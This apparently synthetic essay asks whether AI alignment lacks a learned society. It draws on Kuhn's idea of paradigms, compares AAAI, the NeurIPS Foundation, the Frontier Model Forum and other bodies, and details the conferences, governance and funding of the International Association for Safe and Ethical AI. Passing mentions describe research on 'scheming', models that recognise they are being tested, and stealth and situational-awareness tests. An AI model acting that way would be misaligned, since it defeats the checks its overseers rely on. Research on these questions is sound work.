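# Professional associations for AI safety and the absence of an alignment learned society

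## What alignment is and why societies are read as a sign of a discipline

A learned society is a membership body for researchers in a subject. It typically runs a journal or a conference, and its members usually choose who governs it. Physicists, chemists and statisticians have had such societies for generations, but AI alignment researchers have none. The closest is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which dates from 2024 and takes members from both AI safety and AI ethics. Historians of science often treat a society as a sign that a field has become a discipline, so the lack of one for alignment raises questions about the state of the research as well as how its researchers organise themselves.

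AI safety is the broad field concerned with preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI. A typical question is how a hospital can tell when a case is of a kind absent from a diagnostic system's training data and should go to a doctor. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, with special concern for systems more capable than people. An alignment researcher might ask how to train a model on scores from another model without teaching it to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, including questions of discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability. One question is whether software that screens job applicants rejects qualified people from one group more often than another, and who should be held responsible if it does. The fields overlap,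 since discrimination the employer never intended is a small alignment problem as well as an ethical one.

Alignment began largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised one of the field's standard thought experiments, in which a machine told to make paperclips makes nothing else, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. By then companies such as DeepMind were giving alignment researchers more money and time than universities could. Later, researchers could also work at nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, funded mostly by donors worried about the risks of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University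 of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". It is now popular with computer science students.

Whether alignment counts as a discipline depends partly on how the word is defined. A discipline is a field with its own questions, standards of good work, training and institutions. *Scholarly Communication in Education Journals* (2016) links the rise of disciplines to networks of specialists, and argues that journals do much to hold these networks together because they endorse what the specialists regard as certified knowledge.

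"Paradigm" is a narrower idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used the word for achievements impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and it sets the standard for judging answers (*Thomas Kuhn*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In a field without a paradigm, called pre-paradigmatic, researchers divide into schools and spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals.

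Kuhn's fullest example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. Some took attraction and friction as basic and treated repulsion as a side effect, some gave attraction and repulsion equal weight, and others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. This last group tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did the most to make his theory the shared one. After that, electricians, as they called themselves, could stop defending first principles. They took up narrower problems with special equipment and increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

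### Kuhn's remark and three ways to read it

Kuhn wrote that the founding of specialist journals and specialists' societies and the claim to a special place in the curriculum "have usually been associated with a group's first reception of a single paradigm". He allowed for exceptions and did not say that one caused the other.

Kuhn also limited the remark in two ways. It excludes fields like medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need. It also covers only the period from the early nineteenth century, when specialised scientific institutions took shape, to a time shortly before 1962 when, in Kuhn's words, "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". After that, a group might presumably found a society because having one looked respectable.

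Both limits matter here. Alignment is about a quarter of a century old, so it falls wholly outside Kuhn's period. It also exists largely because people fear what badly directed AI would do, which puts it nearer to medicine or engineering than to the study of electricity in 1750. Taken strictly, the remark predicts nothing about alignment. Anyone who wants to apply it needs a looser version, and there are at least three:

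- A society is evidence of a discipline. Societies tend to turn up where disciplines are, so finding one raises the odds that a field is a discipline and finding none lowers them.
- A society is a cause of a discipline. It helps to make one, for instance by bringing scattered researchers together or by settling what counts as good work.
- A society is a requirement. A field without one is not a discipline, whatever else it has.

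Kuhn's history counts heavily against requiring a discipline to have a specialist society. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, mathematics and astronomy had firm paradigms in prehistory, and electricians acquired theirs between 1740 and 1780, decades before fields commonly formed specialist societies. A defender could limit the requirement to modern fields, but it would then rest on little more than present custom.

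In Kuhn's account, the paradigm comes first and turns a loose group into a profession or a discipline, which conflicts with the claim that societies cause disciplines. Kuhn revised parts of that account in the 1969 postscript to *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* but kept the order. He now held that even the competing schools of an immature science have paradigms of a sort. A mature science acquires a different kind of paradigm, which identifies hard puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. Many of the marks of a developed science follow from acquiring it. Politi's *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA* quotes a passage in which Kuhn, late in life, described the birth of specialties in similar terms. A specialty splits off from a parent field, or grows up where two fields overlap,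 and only gradually acquires journals, a professional society and often university chairs. None of this proves that societies have no effect on their fields, but Kuhn's account doesn't support the claim that they do.

The evidential reading has more support, and Kuhn relied on it. Kuhn had defined a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm, and a paradigm as what such a community shares. As Politi points out, this is circular, and the way out is to identify communities without mentioning paradigms. For big groups such as physicists or chemists, Kuhn thought it would be enough to look at people's professional societies, highest degrees and the journals they read. Small groups would need other evidence. To identify the phage group (biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria) before it became famous, a historian would have to look at who attended special conferences,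 who received drafts, who wrote to whom and who cited whom. Kuhn regarded communities of this size, with perhaps a hundred members or fewer, as the units that produce scientific knowledge, and someone who only counted societies would miss them.

### A society without an accepted result: parapsychology

Parapsychology is the study of supposed psychic abilities such as telepathy and precognition (knowing future events by no ordinary means). Its researchers have most of what Kuhn listed. The Parapsychological Association dates from 1957 and had about 300 members in 2002. It holds annual conferences and has nine elected directors. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Parapsychological Association (PA)*, a professional member must have written a paper of publishable quality, normally needs nominations from two professional members, and must win six votes on the membership committee. A separate research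 centre publishes the peer-reviewed *Journal of Parapsychology*, which is affiliated with the association and some twenty years older.

Since 1969 the association has also been an affiliate of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the large general body that publishes *Science*. Mindfield's *The PA-AAAS Issue*, from the association's own bulletin, prints an account by E. Douglas Dean, the chemist who led the campaign for affiliation. The first application failed in 1963, the AAAS board blocked a second in 1967, and a committee voted down a third in 1968. The fourth reached the AAAS council in December 1969, where one member called parapsychology a "null science", arguing that its phenomena do not exist. Bentley Glass, the AAAS president, replied that in the committee's view the phenomena might indeed not exist, but the association admitted critics and used scientific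 methods, so its investigations could count as scientific. The anthropologist Margaret Mead spoke in favour. Dean, watching from the observers' gallery, estimated 160 to 180 hands for and 30 to 35 against.

So the AAAS endorsed the parapsychologists' methods and took no position on their results. In 1979 the physicist John Wheeler, who had voted against the affiliation as a member of the AAAS board, urged the AAAS to end it. In remarks that The New York Review of Books printed that year, he objected that the title of affiliate gave parapsychologists' fundraising "an air of legitimacy", and said that every real science has hundreds of hard results while parapsychology had none.

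Researchers still disagree about parapsychology's results. In *Will the debate about 'psi' ever be settled?* (Roe, French and Taylor, 2024), the sceptic Chris French thinks that parapsychology at its best is as scientific as psychology, and he does not call it a pseudoscience. But he objects that it has no effect reliable enough to show students in a laboratory class. An experiment on precognition had looked like a strong candidate when researchers pooled 14 studies. Ten laboratories then repeated it in 2023 with 2,115 participants, who succeeded in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, about the rate expected by chance. The parapsychologist Chris Roe replies that the experimenters were unusually hostile to the idea and that many of the trials took place in groups, either of which might have affected the outcome.

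French's laboratory class is close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm in the strict sense, a concrete solved problem that students learn from. Parapsychology has questions, methods, a journal and a society, so it may well be a discipline by an institutional definition, but it lacks an achievement that scientists at large accept. A society is therefore weak evidence that a field has a paradigm, which is what Kuhn's remark was about.

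The case also fits poorly with the view that societies make disciplines. A society can get researchers a hearing, but this one could not give its members a result that others were able to repeat. Dean expected affiliation to strengthen parapsychologists' positions in universities, bring in members and perhaps make money easier to find. Annalisa Ventola, the association's executive director, asked in the same 2016 issue of Mindfield why its members still imagined themselves outside science. She found no systematic bias against the field at the AAAS, and thought the association's sessions at AAAS meetings had done some good.

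### A discipline without a society of the usual kind: machine learning

Machine learning is a better test than parapsychology of the claim that a discipline requires a society, because parapsychology has a society. Universities teach machine learning and hire in it, and a large industry depends on it, yet no member-governed society runs its main conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. It also does poorly on another of Kuhn's markers, journals. Transformer reports that even senior researchers have largely given up established journals in favour of preprint servers, where papers appear before peer review. If a discipline required a society, machine learning would not count as a discipline, which is hard to believe.

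The general computing societies are open to both machine learning and alignment researchers, so if they meet the requirement for machine learning, they also meet it for alignment. If machine learning is instead exempt because it is a technology, and Kuhn exempted technologies, the same exemption would cover most of alignment.

### How much the absence can tell

The missing society is therefore evidence that alignment is not a discipline, and its strength depends on how common societies are among disciplines and among other organised fields of research. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of disciplines have a society and only 10% of other fields do. Then learning that a field has none divides the odds that it is a discipline by nine (0.1/0.9). If cases like parapsychology are common, so that 60% of other fields have societies, the odds are divided by only four (0.1/0.4). If cases like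 machine learning are common too, so that only 70% of disciplines have a society, the odds fall by just a quarter (0.3/0.4). One example of each kind can't establish the real rates, but both are reasons to treat the absence as weaker evidence. The field's youth is another, if specialties acquire societies as gradually as Kuhn came to think.

The absence of an alignment society is therefore weak evidence that alignment researchers do not yet share a body of accepted achievements. It could also be because they have found other ways to meet and publish, or because nobody has taken the trouble to found a society. It cannot show that alignment is not a discipline, and it is no reason to think that founding a society would make it one.

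Researchers' agreements and disagreements are better evidence of whether the field is a discipline. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally) "misguided". Another group of researchers has warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, risk repeating the failures of ape-language research fifty years ago. These disputes are about whether a whole line of work is sound or worth doing, so they resemble the disputes among electricians before Franklin more than those after him, though two disputes are a small sample.

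## What counts as a learned society, and which AI bodies qualify

Whether alignment lacks a learned society depends on what counts as one, and names are a poor guide. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, is a network of institutions that no researcher can join. No official test exists, but five features cover most of the clear cases:

- Individuals join, and they get in on the strength of their work in the field.
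- Members elect the people who govern.
- The society certifies research: qualified reviewers judge publicly, through a journal or a reviewed meeting, whether a piece of work meets the field's standards.
- It exists for the sake of a subject and not to advance a policy.
- No single outside party controls its money.

These features tend to occur together because each makes the others easier to keep. Members admitted for their research can tell whether a candidate for office understands the field, which makes elections worthwhile. Elected officers answer to people who will submit papers, so they have a reason to keep the reviewing fair. Income from journal subscriptions or conference registration fees lets a society do without a patron. A patron who paid for everything could overrule the voters, and a society with a policy to promote would be tempted to accept weak papers that supported it.

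A society can therefore lack one feature and still qualify, as long as the rest make up for it. For example, if it admits anyone who pays, peer review can still maintain the standard of its publications. Losing several features is more serious. A society without individual members has no one to vote in elections, so no one outside the board can correct the board's mistakes.

A reasonable rule is that a body qualifies if it has at least four of the five features, with some allowance for those it has only in part. The threshold is a judgement call, and lowering it to three would also include the foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference.

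None of the five concerns whether the research is right, so the Parapsychological Association qualifies whatever one thinks of telepathy.

### Neighbouring kinds of body

People sometimes confuse learned societies with four other kinds of organisation:

- A professional association is for the practitioners of an occupation. It sets standards of conduct or competence and speaks for the occupation. The American Bar Association, which publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, is one.
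- A trade association has companies as members and represents their shared interests, as the Semiconductor Industry Association does for American chipmakers.
- An advocacy organisation forms around a policy aim. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.
- A national academy honours eminent researchers from many fields and advises the government. At the US National Academy of Sciences, existing members elect the new ones.

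The national academy is the hardest of these to tell apart from a learned society. The US academy picks its members for their research, elects its own council and publishes a well-known journal. But it covers every science, and most good researchers will never get in, so the working researchers of one field can't use it to meet and govern themselves.

### AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is the clearest case of a learned society in AI. Its bylaws give it scientific and educational purposes, "to promote research in, and responsible use of, artificial intelligence". They forbid it to take part in election campaigns or to make lobbying a substantial part of its work. Promoting responsible use is hardly a policy aim, since people on every side of AI policy say they want it.

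AAAI's weakest point as a learned society is admission. It welcomes "anyone with an interest in artificial intelligence research and development", and a person becomes a member once it accepts their application and dues. Regular membership costs $135 a year and student membership $50. Some societies are much stricter. According to its *Regular Membership* page, the American Association of Immunologists requires applicants to have publications, not counting abstracts and unpublished papers. AAAI does select its Fellows on merit, through a committee of existing Fellows.

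Each regular member has one vote in elections, and students have none. The members elect twelve councillors, four a year for three-year terms. They also elect a president-elect, who spends two years in that post, then two as president and two as past president. The council needs the members' approval to change the number of councillors or lengthen their terms.

In practice the members may have less power than this suggests. A nominating committee, made up of the past president and the outgoing councillors, draws up the ballot. The bylaws require it to find at least one candidate for president-elect and at least as many council candidates as there are seats, so an election could offer no choice. But voters can write in other names for the council, and 5% of the electorate, or 500 members, can petition to put a candidate for councillor on the ballot.

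AAAI doesn't appear to depend on a patron either. ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence*, which collects the association's tax filings, lists revenue of $5.07 million for 2024. About 90% came from "program services", the tax form's term for income from a nonprofit's own activities, and none came from contributions. Contributions had supplied half the revenue in 2021, but they fell to zero the next year while program income tripled, which looks more like a change in bookkeeping than a loss of donors. AAAI had net assets of $18.3 million at the end of 2024, enough for about four years of spending, so it could probably survive the loss of any one funder.

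AAAI also does some of the work of a professional association. It has a code of ethics for everyone who works in AI, adapted from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large general society for computing. ACM also qualifies as a learned society because, like AAAI, it has open membership, elected officers, and reviewed conferences and journals.

### The NeurIPS Foundation

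The NeurIPS Foundation runs the NeurIPS conference, so it certifies a large share of the best-known work in machine learning, but nobody can join it. Researchers who submit papers, review them or buy tickets don't get a vote. Terrence Sejnowski has been president since 1993, and former conference chairs have traditionally filled the board.

The foundation does consult people when choosing conference organisers. For the 2026 conference, it put out an open call and received hundreds of applications (NeurIPS, 2026). The board appointed the senior programme chair, Finale Doshi-Velez, who then chose the team of programme chairs. The general chairs filled the remaining posts, drawing on the applications and on recommendations from people they trusted. This process is fairly open, but the board and chairs still make the selections.

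Of the fifteen officers and board members in NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026), eight work for companies, including four at Google Research or Google DeepMind. That is reason for some wariness, though no one company has a majority. The foundation also does not appear to depend on a single sponsor. According to ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, it took in $10.8 million in the year to May 2024, more than twice AAAI's revenue, with 61% coming from program services and 25% from contributions. Even if one sponsor had made all the contributions, it would have provided only a quarter of the income.

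The foundation has a subject, certifies research and is probably independent, but it has no members and therefore no elections. Its authors and reviewers may be members in practice, and experienced researchers may run a conference better than elected ones would. But machine learning researchers who think the board has made a bad decision have no procedure for replacing it, whereas 500 discontented AAAI members can at least put a rival candidate on the ballot.

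The International Neural Network Society (INNS), which covers some of the same subjects, shows that a society in this field can hold elections. INNS's *Leadership* describes a board whose governors-at-large are elected to three-year terms, about a third of them each year. The society has its own journal, *Neural Networks*, and its *Bylaws of the International Neural Network Society* provide for members' voting rights, written ballots and petitions. INNS qualifies as a learned society, but neural network researchers have mostly taken their best work to conferences they don't govern. Most of the famous papers on neural networks from the past decade appeared outside INNS, many of them at NeurIPS.

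### Bodies whose members are organisations

Several of the best-known bodies in AI safety and ethics don't qualify as learned societies because individuals can't join them. Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies launched in 2016, works on "best practices, research, and public dialogue". The members listed on an older version of its website are technology companies, civil society groups and research institutions, and more than half are non-profits. They include two learned societies, AAAI and ACM.

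Partnership on AI is probably best called a coalition, since it has too many non-profit members to be a trade association. How much influence the non-profits have is disputed. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes.

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association with a safety remit, because its member companies decide what it does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its members are companies that build the most advanced AI models, and their fees pay for it. Some of its output resembles a learned society's, since it publishes technical reports and supports safety research.

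The China AI Safety and Development Association is a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and policy institutes. Its members presented it in Paris in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other governments had set up. It gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese partner on AI safety. This is useful, but researchers don't join it or elect its leaders, and reviewing their papers isn't its purpose.

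### Bodies that individuals can join

Other bodies do take individuals, but mostly as practitioners. The IAPP began as an association for people who handle privacy inside companies and governments, and it now also offers a credential in AI governance. The exam tests whether a person knows the relevant laws and frameworks, and an organisation could run it very well without being able to judge research. A learned society certifies research through its journal. The reviewers judge whether a paper adds something sound to what the field knows, and they may never learn the author's name.

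Smaller groups have formed around AI ethics. HCAIA's *Membership* describes the organisation as a global network of professionals interested in responsible AI, and lists discussion groups, webinars, toolkits and discounted summit tickets as member benefits. None of these gives members control of the organisation or an evaluation of their research.

The Ethical AI Network is free to join. Its *Membership is contribution* explains that people become members by contributing to principles, frameworks and open-source tools that a separate institute maintains. This comes closer to admitting people on the merit of their work, but the work is mainly guidance and software for organisations that use AI. The Association of AI Ethicists is named after an occupation rather than a subject, which suggests a professional association, though a name is weak evidence.

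The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI comes closer to a learned society than any of these. The verdicts on the others are:

| Body | Learned society? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Yes | Members elect the council and its conference certifies research; only admission is loose |
| ACM | Yes | Much the same as AAAI, for computing as a whole |
| INNS | Yes | It has elected governors and its own journal |
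| NeurIPS Foundation | No, but close | It certifies research but has no members and so no elections |
| Partnership on AI | No | Its members are organisations, and much of its work is on industry practice |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | It is a trade association: AI companies belong to it, pay for it and govern it |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No | Its members are institutions, and it acts as China's counterpart to national safety institutes |
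| IAPP | No | It certifies practitioners' knowledge, not research |
| HCAIA | Probably not | It offers networking and training to professionals |
| Ethical AI Network | Probably not | Members help with an institute's guidance and tools |

The NeurIPS Foundation is the most debatable case. It qualifies as a learned society if the main criterion is who judges research, but not if the criterion is self-government. The question matters little for alignment, because the foundation covers machine learning as a whole.

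### What the existing societies offer safety and ethics research

Learned societies already back part of the subject. Since 2018, AAAI and ACM have jointly run the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), with ACM acting through its special interest group on AI. AIES papers are peer-reviewed, and the conference's community includes lawyers, philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists.

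AAAI and ACM share the work of certifying AIES papers. The conference website, including its *Keynote Speakers* page (2026), directs authors to AAAI's publication policies and ACM's policy on peer review. ACM's digital library holds the proceedings for 2018 to 2022, and AAAI hosts those for 2024 and 2025. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, gave the opening keynote in October 2026 on how deregulation and excitement about AI threaten human rights protections. Researchers who work on AI ethics questions like these can publish under the name of an existing learned society without founding a new one.

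AAAI's main conference has a track for alignment research. AAAI (2025) published that year's alignment track as a separate volume of 586 pages, or roughly 65 papers at about nine pages each. The 2026 track had more than 95 papers, so it seems to have grown by about half in a year. According to AAAI, alignment is one of three technical tracks at the 2027 conference, alongside the main track and one on AI for social impact.

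In its call for papers for 2027, AAAI (2026) sets separate review criteria for the track. Reviewers consider whether a paper addresses a problem central to making AI systems safe, secure and aligned with human values, and whether it engages with earlier work in alignment. They also look for a new method or perspective, an adequate evaluation, and measurements or tools that other researchers can build on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, both at MIT, chair the track. Its topics include how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and what happens to a safety test when the system recognises that it is being tested.

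AAAI won't transfer papers between its alignment track and its main track, so a paper that the alignment reviewers reject has no second chance at the same conference. The alignment track's stated goal is to put alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". This is a considerable change for a subject that was recently on the fringe, and it came from an existing society rather than one that alignment researchers had to found.

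Judging by the 2026 papers, the track's boundaries are loose. Many of the titles in AAAI (2026) are plainly about alignment, including one paper on misalignment that comes from treating means as ends and another on confirmation bias as an obstacle to supervising AI. Others belong to AI ethics or governance, such as a study of language models' bias against 93 stigmatised groups and a paper on systems for reporting harms from AI. But the volume also includes a benchmark for essay writing in Chinese, a paper on how well models that handle images and text perceive colour, and a method for scoring the realism of 3D shapes.

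Some of these papers may have more to do with alignment than their titles suggest. "Alignment" also has a broader technical use, in which a picture can be well or badly aligned with its caption or with viewers' preferences. Perhaps the reviewers accepted that use, or perhaps some authors treated the track as another way into a competitive conference. Either way, acceptance is good evidence that a paper is competent AI research, but weaker evidence that it advances alignment in the narrower sense. A specialist society would presumably care more about the difference, although it would also have to decide where the boundary lies.

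AAAI's elections don't give alignment researchers control of the track. Those researchers vote as individual members of a society for all of AI, where they are surely a minority, and the bylaws reserve no council seats for them. If a future council decided to drop the track or merge it with another, they could object and petition like any other members, but they could not decide the matter themselves. The track also leaves out much of their informal work, which appears on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site outside any learned society.

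## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is hard to classify because it has individual members and a reviewed conference but began as an attempt to influence governments. In November 2023, Britain hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined IASEAI, progress towards cooperation between governments then stalled. In May 2024, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell became chair of a steering committee that set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". IASEAI incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024 and held its first conference in February 2025.

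"Stalled" is a little strong, since South Korea and Britain held a second summit in Seoul in the same month that the committee first met. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records that 16 technology companies announced safety commitments before the summit, and that 27 states and the European Union signed a declaration. The companies' commitments were voluntary, and the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and makes grants, complained at the time that goodwill was not enough.

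According to CDAC Network, IASEAI's strategy is to develop the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI" and to press for enforceable rules in place of self-regulation by industry. IASEAI has therefore had both a scientific and a policy aim from the start.

### The first conference, February 2025

The first conference took place on 6–7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, just before the French government's AI Action Summit. Attendance was free but required an invitation. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people applied by submitting a statement of interest or proposing a talk or poster. The organisers wanted a mix of academics, campaigners, journalists, officials and people from industry.

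The conference had more than 40 talks, with tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have both warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, who are better known for work on AI's present effects on society. Others came from outside AI research, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa.

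The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes a video keynote by Geoffrey Hinton. He argued that researchers need to agree on whether AI systems understand language in roughly the way people do, because otherwise people may misjudge what the systems can do. Hinton thinks the systems do understand language this way, and that they have a large advantage over people in sharing what they learn. People pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences, while copies of an AI model can exchange trillions of bits.

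Evi Micha's talk was alignment research in the narrow sense. Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting scores so that the answers people tend to choose score higher. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, puts the probability that a person prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* at *eᵃ*/(*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*). People disagree, so fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices amounts to combining their preferences, much as an election does. Social choice theory, which studies voting, has principles for doing this fairly. A typical one is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should place that option higher. Micha showed that the usual model violates basic principles of this sort and proposed other rules for learning the scores.

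The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield spoke on a panel about existential risk and who should decide when AI is safe enough. Hadfield argued that nobody yet knows which limits and standards to impose, but that governments should already be building the capacity to impose them. The other panellists were Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department; Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford; and Nicolas Moës, who runs a policy organisation.

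On the second day IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. It asked them to recognise how significant recent developments in AI are, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and spend more public money on research. It also called for binding safety standards and international cooperation. In *IASEAI '25* (2025), a participant from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noted that the statement came just before the Paris summit, when it had the best chance of reaching governments.

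According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the ten points came out of the research and discussion at the conference. But the organisers probably arrived with a draft, since a two-day meeting with more than 40 talks leaves little time to agree on ten demands. If so, the statement is better evidence of what IASEAI's leaders wanted than of what the participants had concluded.

CDAC Network reports that the conference drew "thousands of participants". Most of them probably watched online, and a plausible estimate is that a few hundred attended in person. IASEAI streamed the event, and ICT4Peace, a group that works on technology and conflict, later pointed its readers to the recordings. The second conference was a day longer and reportedly brought a little over 800 people to Paris. If thousands had attended in person in 2025, attendance would have fallen by more than half even as the programme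 grew.

### The second conference and its proceedings

The second conference met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 24–26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. Some of the attendees were probably not researchers, because the programme also drew on industry, public policy and civil society.

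The main change from 2025 was peer review. AAAI Press' *Proceedings of the 2nd IASEAI Conference (IASEAI'26)* (2026) reports that the conference accepted 92 of 300 submitted research papers, or 31%. Review was double-blind, and authors could respond to the reviews before the organisers made final decisions. The conference also had 33 selected talks, five panels, keynotes and a day of workshops.

Of the 92 papers, 57 were archival, meaning they appear in full in the proceedings and count as formal publications. The other 35 appear only as titles and abstracts. The abstract-only option suits lawyers and philosophers, who usually want to publish in a journal later and might stay away if presenting at the conference prevented that. But for more than a third of the accepted papers, readers can't check the work from the proceedings alone.

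AAAI Press published the volume in July 2026, and AAAI holds the copyright. According to AAAI Press's instructions to authors, its staff check formatting, copyright forms and the information that search engines use. IASEAI's own reviewers had already judged the research, so IASEAI certifies the papers and leaves their production and distribution to AAAI, an established learned society.

The organisers, who included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the roboticist Jaime Fernández Fisac, two of the volume's editors, built 15 parallel sessions around questions that no single field could answer, rather than sorting them into alignment, fairness and policy. The questions included what part AI should play in human conflict and how to protect vulnerable users. Each session ended with a moderated discussion. One session, described in the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at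 UNESCO, Paris*, covered an index of AI and human rights, a comparison of countries' AI policies, and work by WITNESS, a human rights group. Technical researchers also took part. DFKI's *IASEAI'2026 Conference* reports that the German AI research centre presented papers on safe AI and ran a workshop to encourage collaboration between disciplines.

The volume is in alphabetical order of first author, so any unbroken stretch should be a fair sample of how much of it is alignment research. Of the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723 of AAAI's edition (Li to Scher), one is squarely about alignment, judging by their titles. It tests advanced models for stealth and for awareness of their own situation, abilities a system would need to pursue its own aims covertly. Two or three more come close, including one on how further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

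Around eleven of the 25, counting these, concern AI safety in the wider sense. They include a paper on testing self-driving cars in rare situations and a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Most of the others are about ethics, law or policy, including biased content, privacy and AI companies' environmental claims. Another presents a method for predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario, a subject more typical of a medical conference.

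If the sample is representative, the whole volume has between two and nine alignment papers. AAAI's alignment track that year was at least ten times as large. Its boundaries were loose, but an alignment researcher looking for colleagues would probably still find more of them there. IASEAI instead offers an audience of lawyers, campaigners and officials who might act on the research.

### Members, affiliates and the Council

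IASEAI has individual members and affiliated organisations. CDAC Network said IASEAI had more than 2,000 members when it announced its affiliation, some time after the first conference. Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)* gives several thousand members and over 120 affiliates in dozens of countries. Those figures come from an automatic summary of an undated video, so they give only a rough idea of size.

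IASEAI's varied affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and ICT4Peace, which joined at IASEAI's invitation. Another affiliate, CDAC Network, works on communication in humanitarian crises and expects affiliation to connect it with researchers and policymakers who share its concerns. An alignment laboratory and a disaster relief group can therefore belong to the same association, although neither would have much use for the other's research.

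Russell is president, and Mark Nitzberg, who also helped edit the 2026 proceedings, is interim executive director. The board includes Amir Banifatemi. The association also has a Council, which develops its policies and gives strategic guidance on community, research, policy and education.

Helen McElhinney, the director of CDAC Network, was appointed to the first Council. McElhinney sits on its community committee and chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. Other committee members include Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance. Most of them work on AI's effects on society, and none is mainly an alignment researcher. This committee may not be typical, since alignment researchers would be more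 likely to serve on a research committee.

CDAC Network does not mention elections in its account of the Council, or dues or conditions of entry in its description of the membership. Unless it left out a members' vote, members can take part in IASEAI's work but cannot choose or remove the people who direct it.

### Who pays

IASEAI's largest known funder is the Future of Life Institute, which approved a $1.85 million grant in 2024, the largest of the six highlighted in its annual report for that year. The institute announced the grant in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), five days before the first conference opened. This support is presumably part of why the conference could be free.

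Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, which tabulates the institute's tax filings, shows a payment to IASEAI of only $1.5 million in 2024. The most likely reason for the gap is that the institute pays in instalments. In the same year, it approved a $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for an 18-month project, and the filing shows half of that sum.

IASEAI had at least one backer besides the Future of Life Institute. Impala, a database of American charities, lists two grants to IASEAI in 2024, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. The larger grant was $1.5 million and the median of the two was $875,000, which implies that the smaller was about $250,000. On those figures, the Future of Life Institute gave the larger grant, 86% of the $1.75 million total.

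The two funders are also connected. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Berkeley initiative $365,000 to support work with Russell's research centre. That money was not for the association, but it makes the initiative a little less independent of the institute.

Individuals or foreign foundations may have given IASEAI money that does not appear in these records. Impala has no tax returns from the association, which would show its total income and spending. The 86% is therefore a share of known grants, not of total income.

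The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), dated 17 July 2026, lists a further grant of $1.95 million. The grant was probably made earlier, because the institute's *2025 Grants* includes IASEAI among that year's recipients. The two grants total $3.8 million.

Members could not easily replace that money. Suppose that each of 2,000 members paid $100 a year. They would contribute $200,000, so the $1.95 million grant would equal almost ten years of dues. The result does not change much at other plausible prices:

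| Hypothetical annual dues | Income from 2,000 members | Years of dues to equal $1.95 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100,000 | 19.5 |
| $100 | $200,000 | 9.75 |
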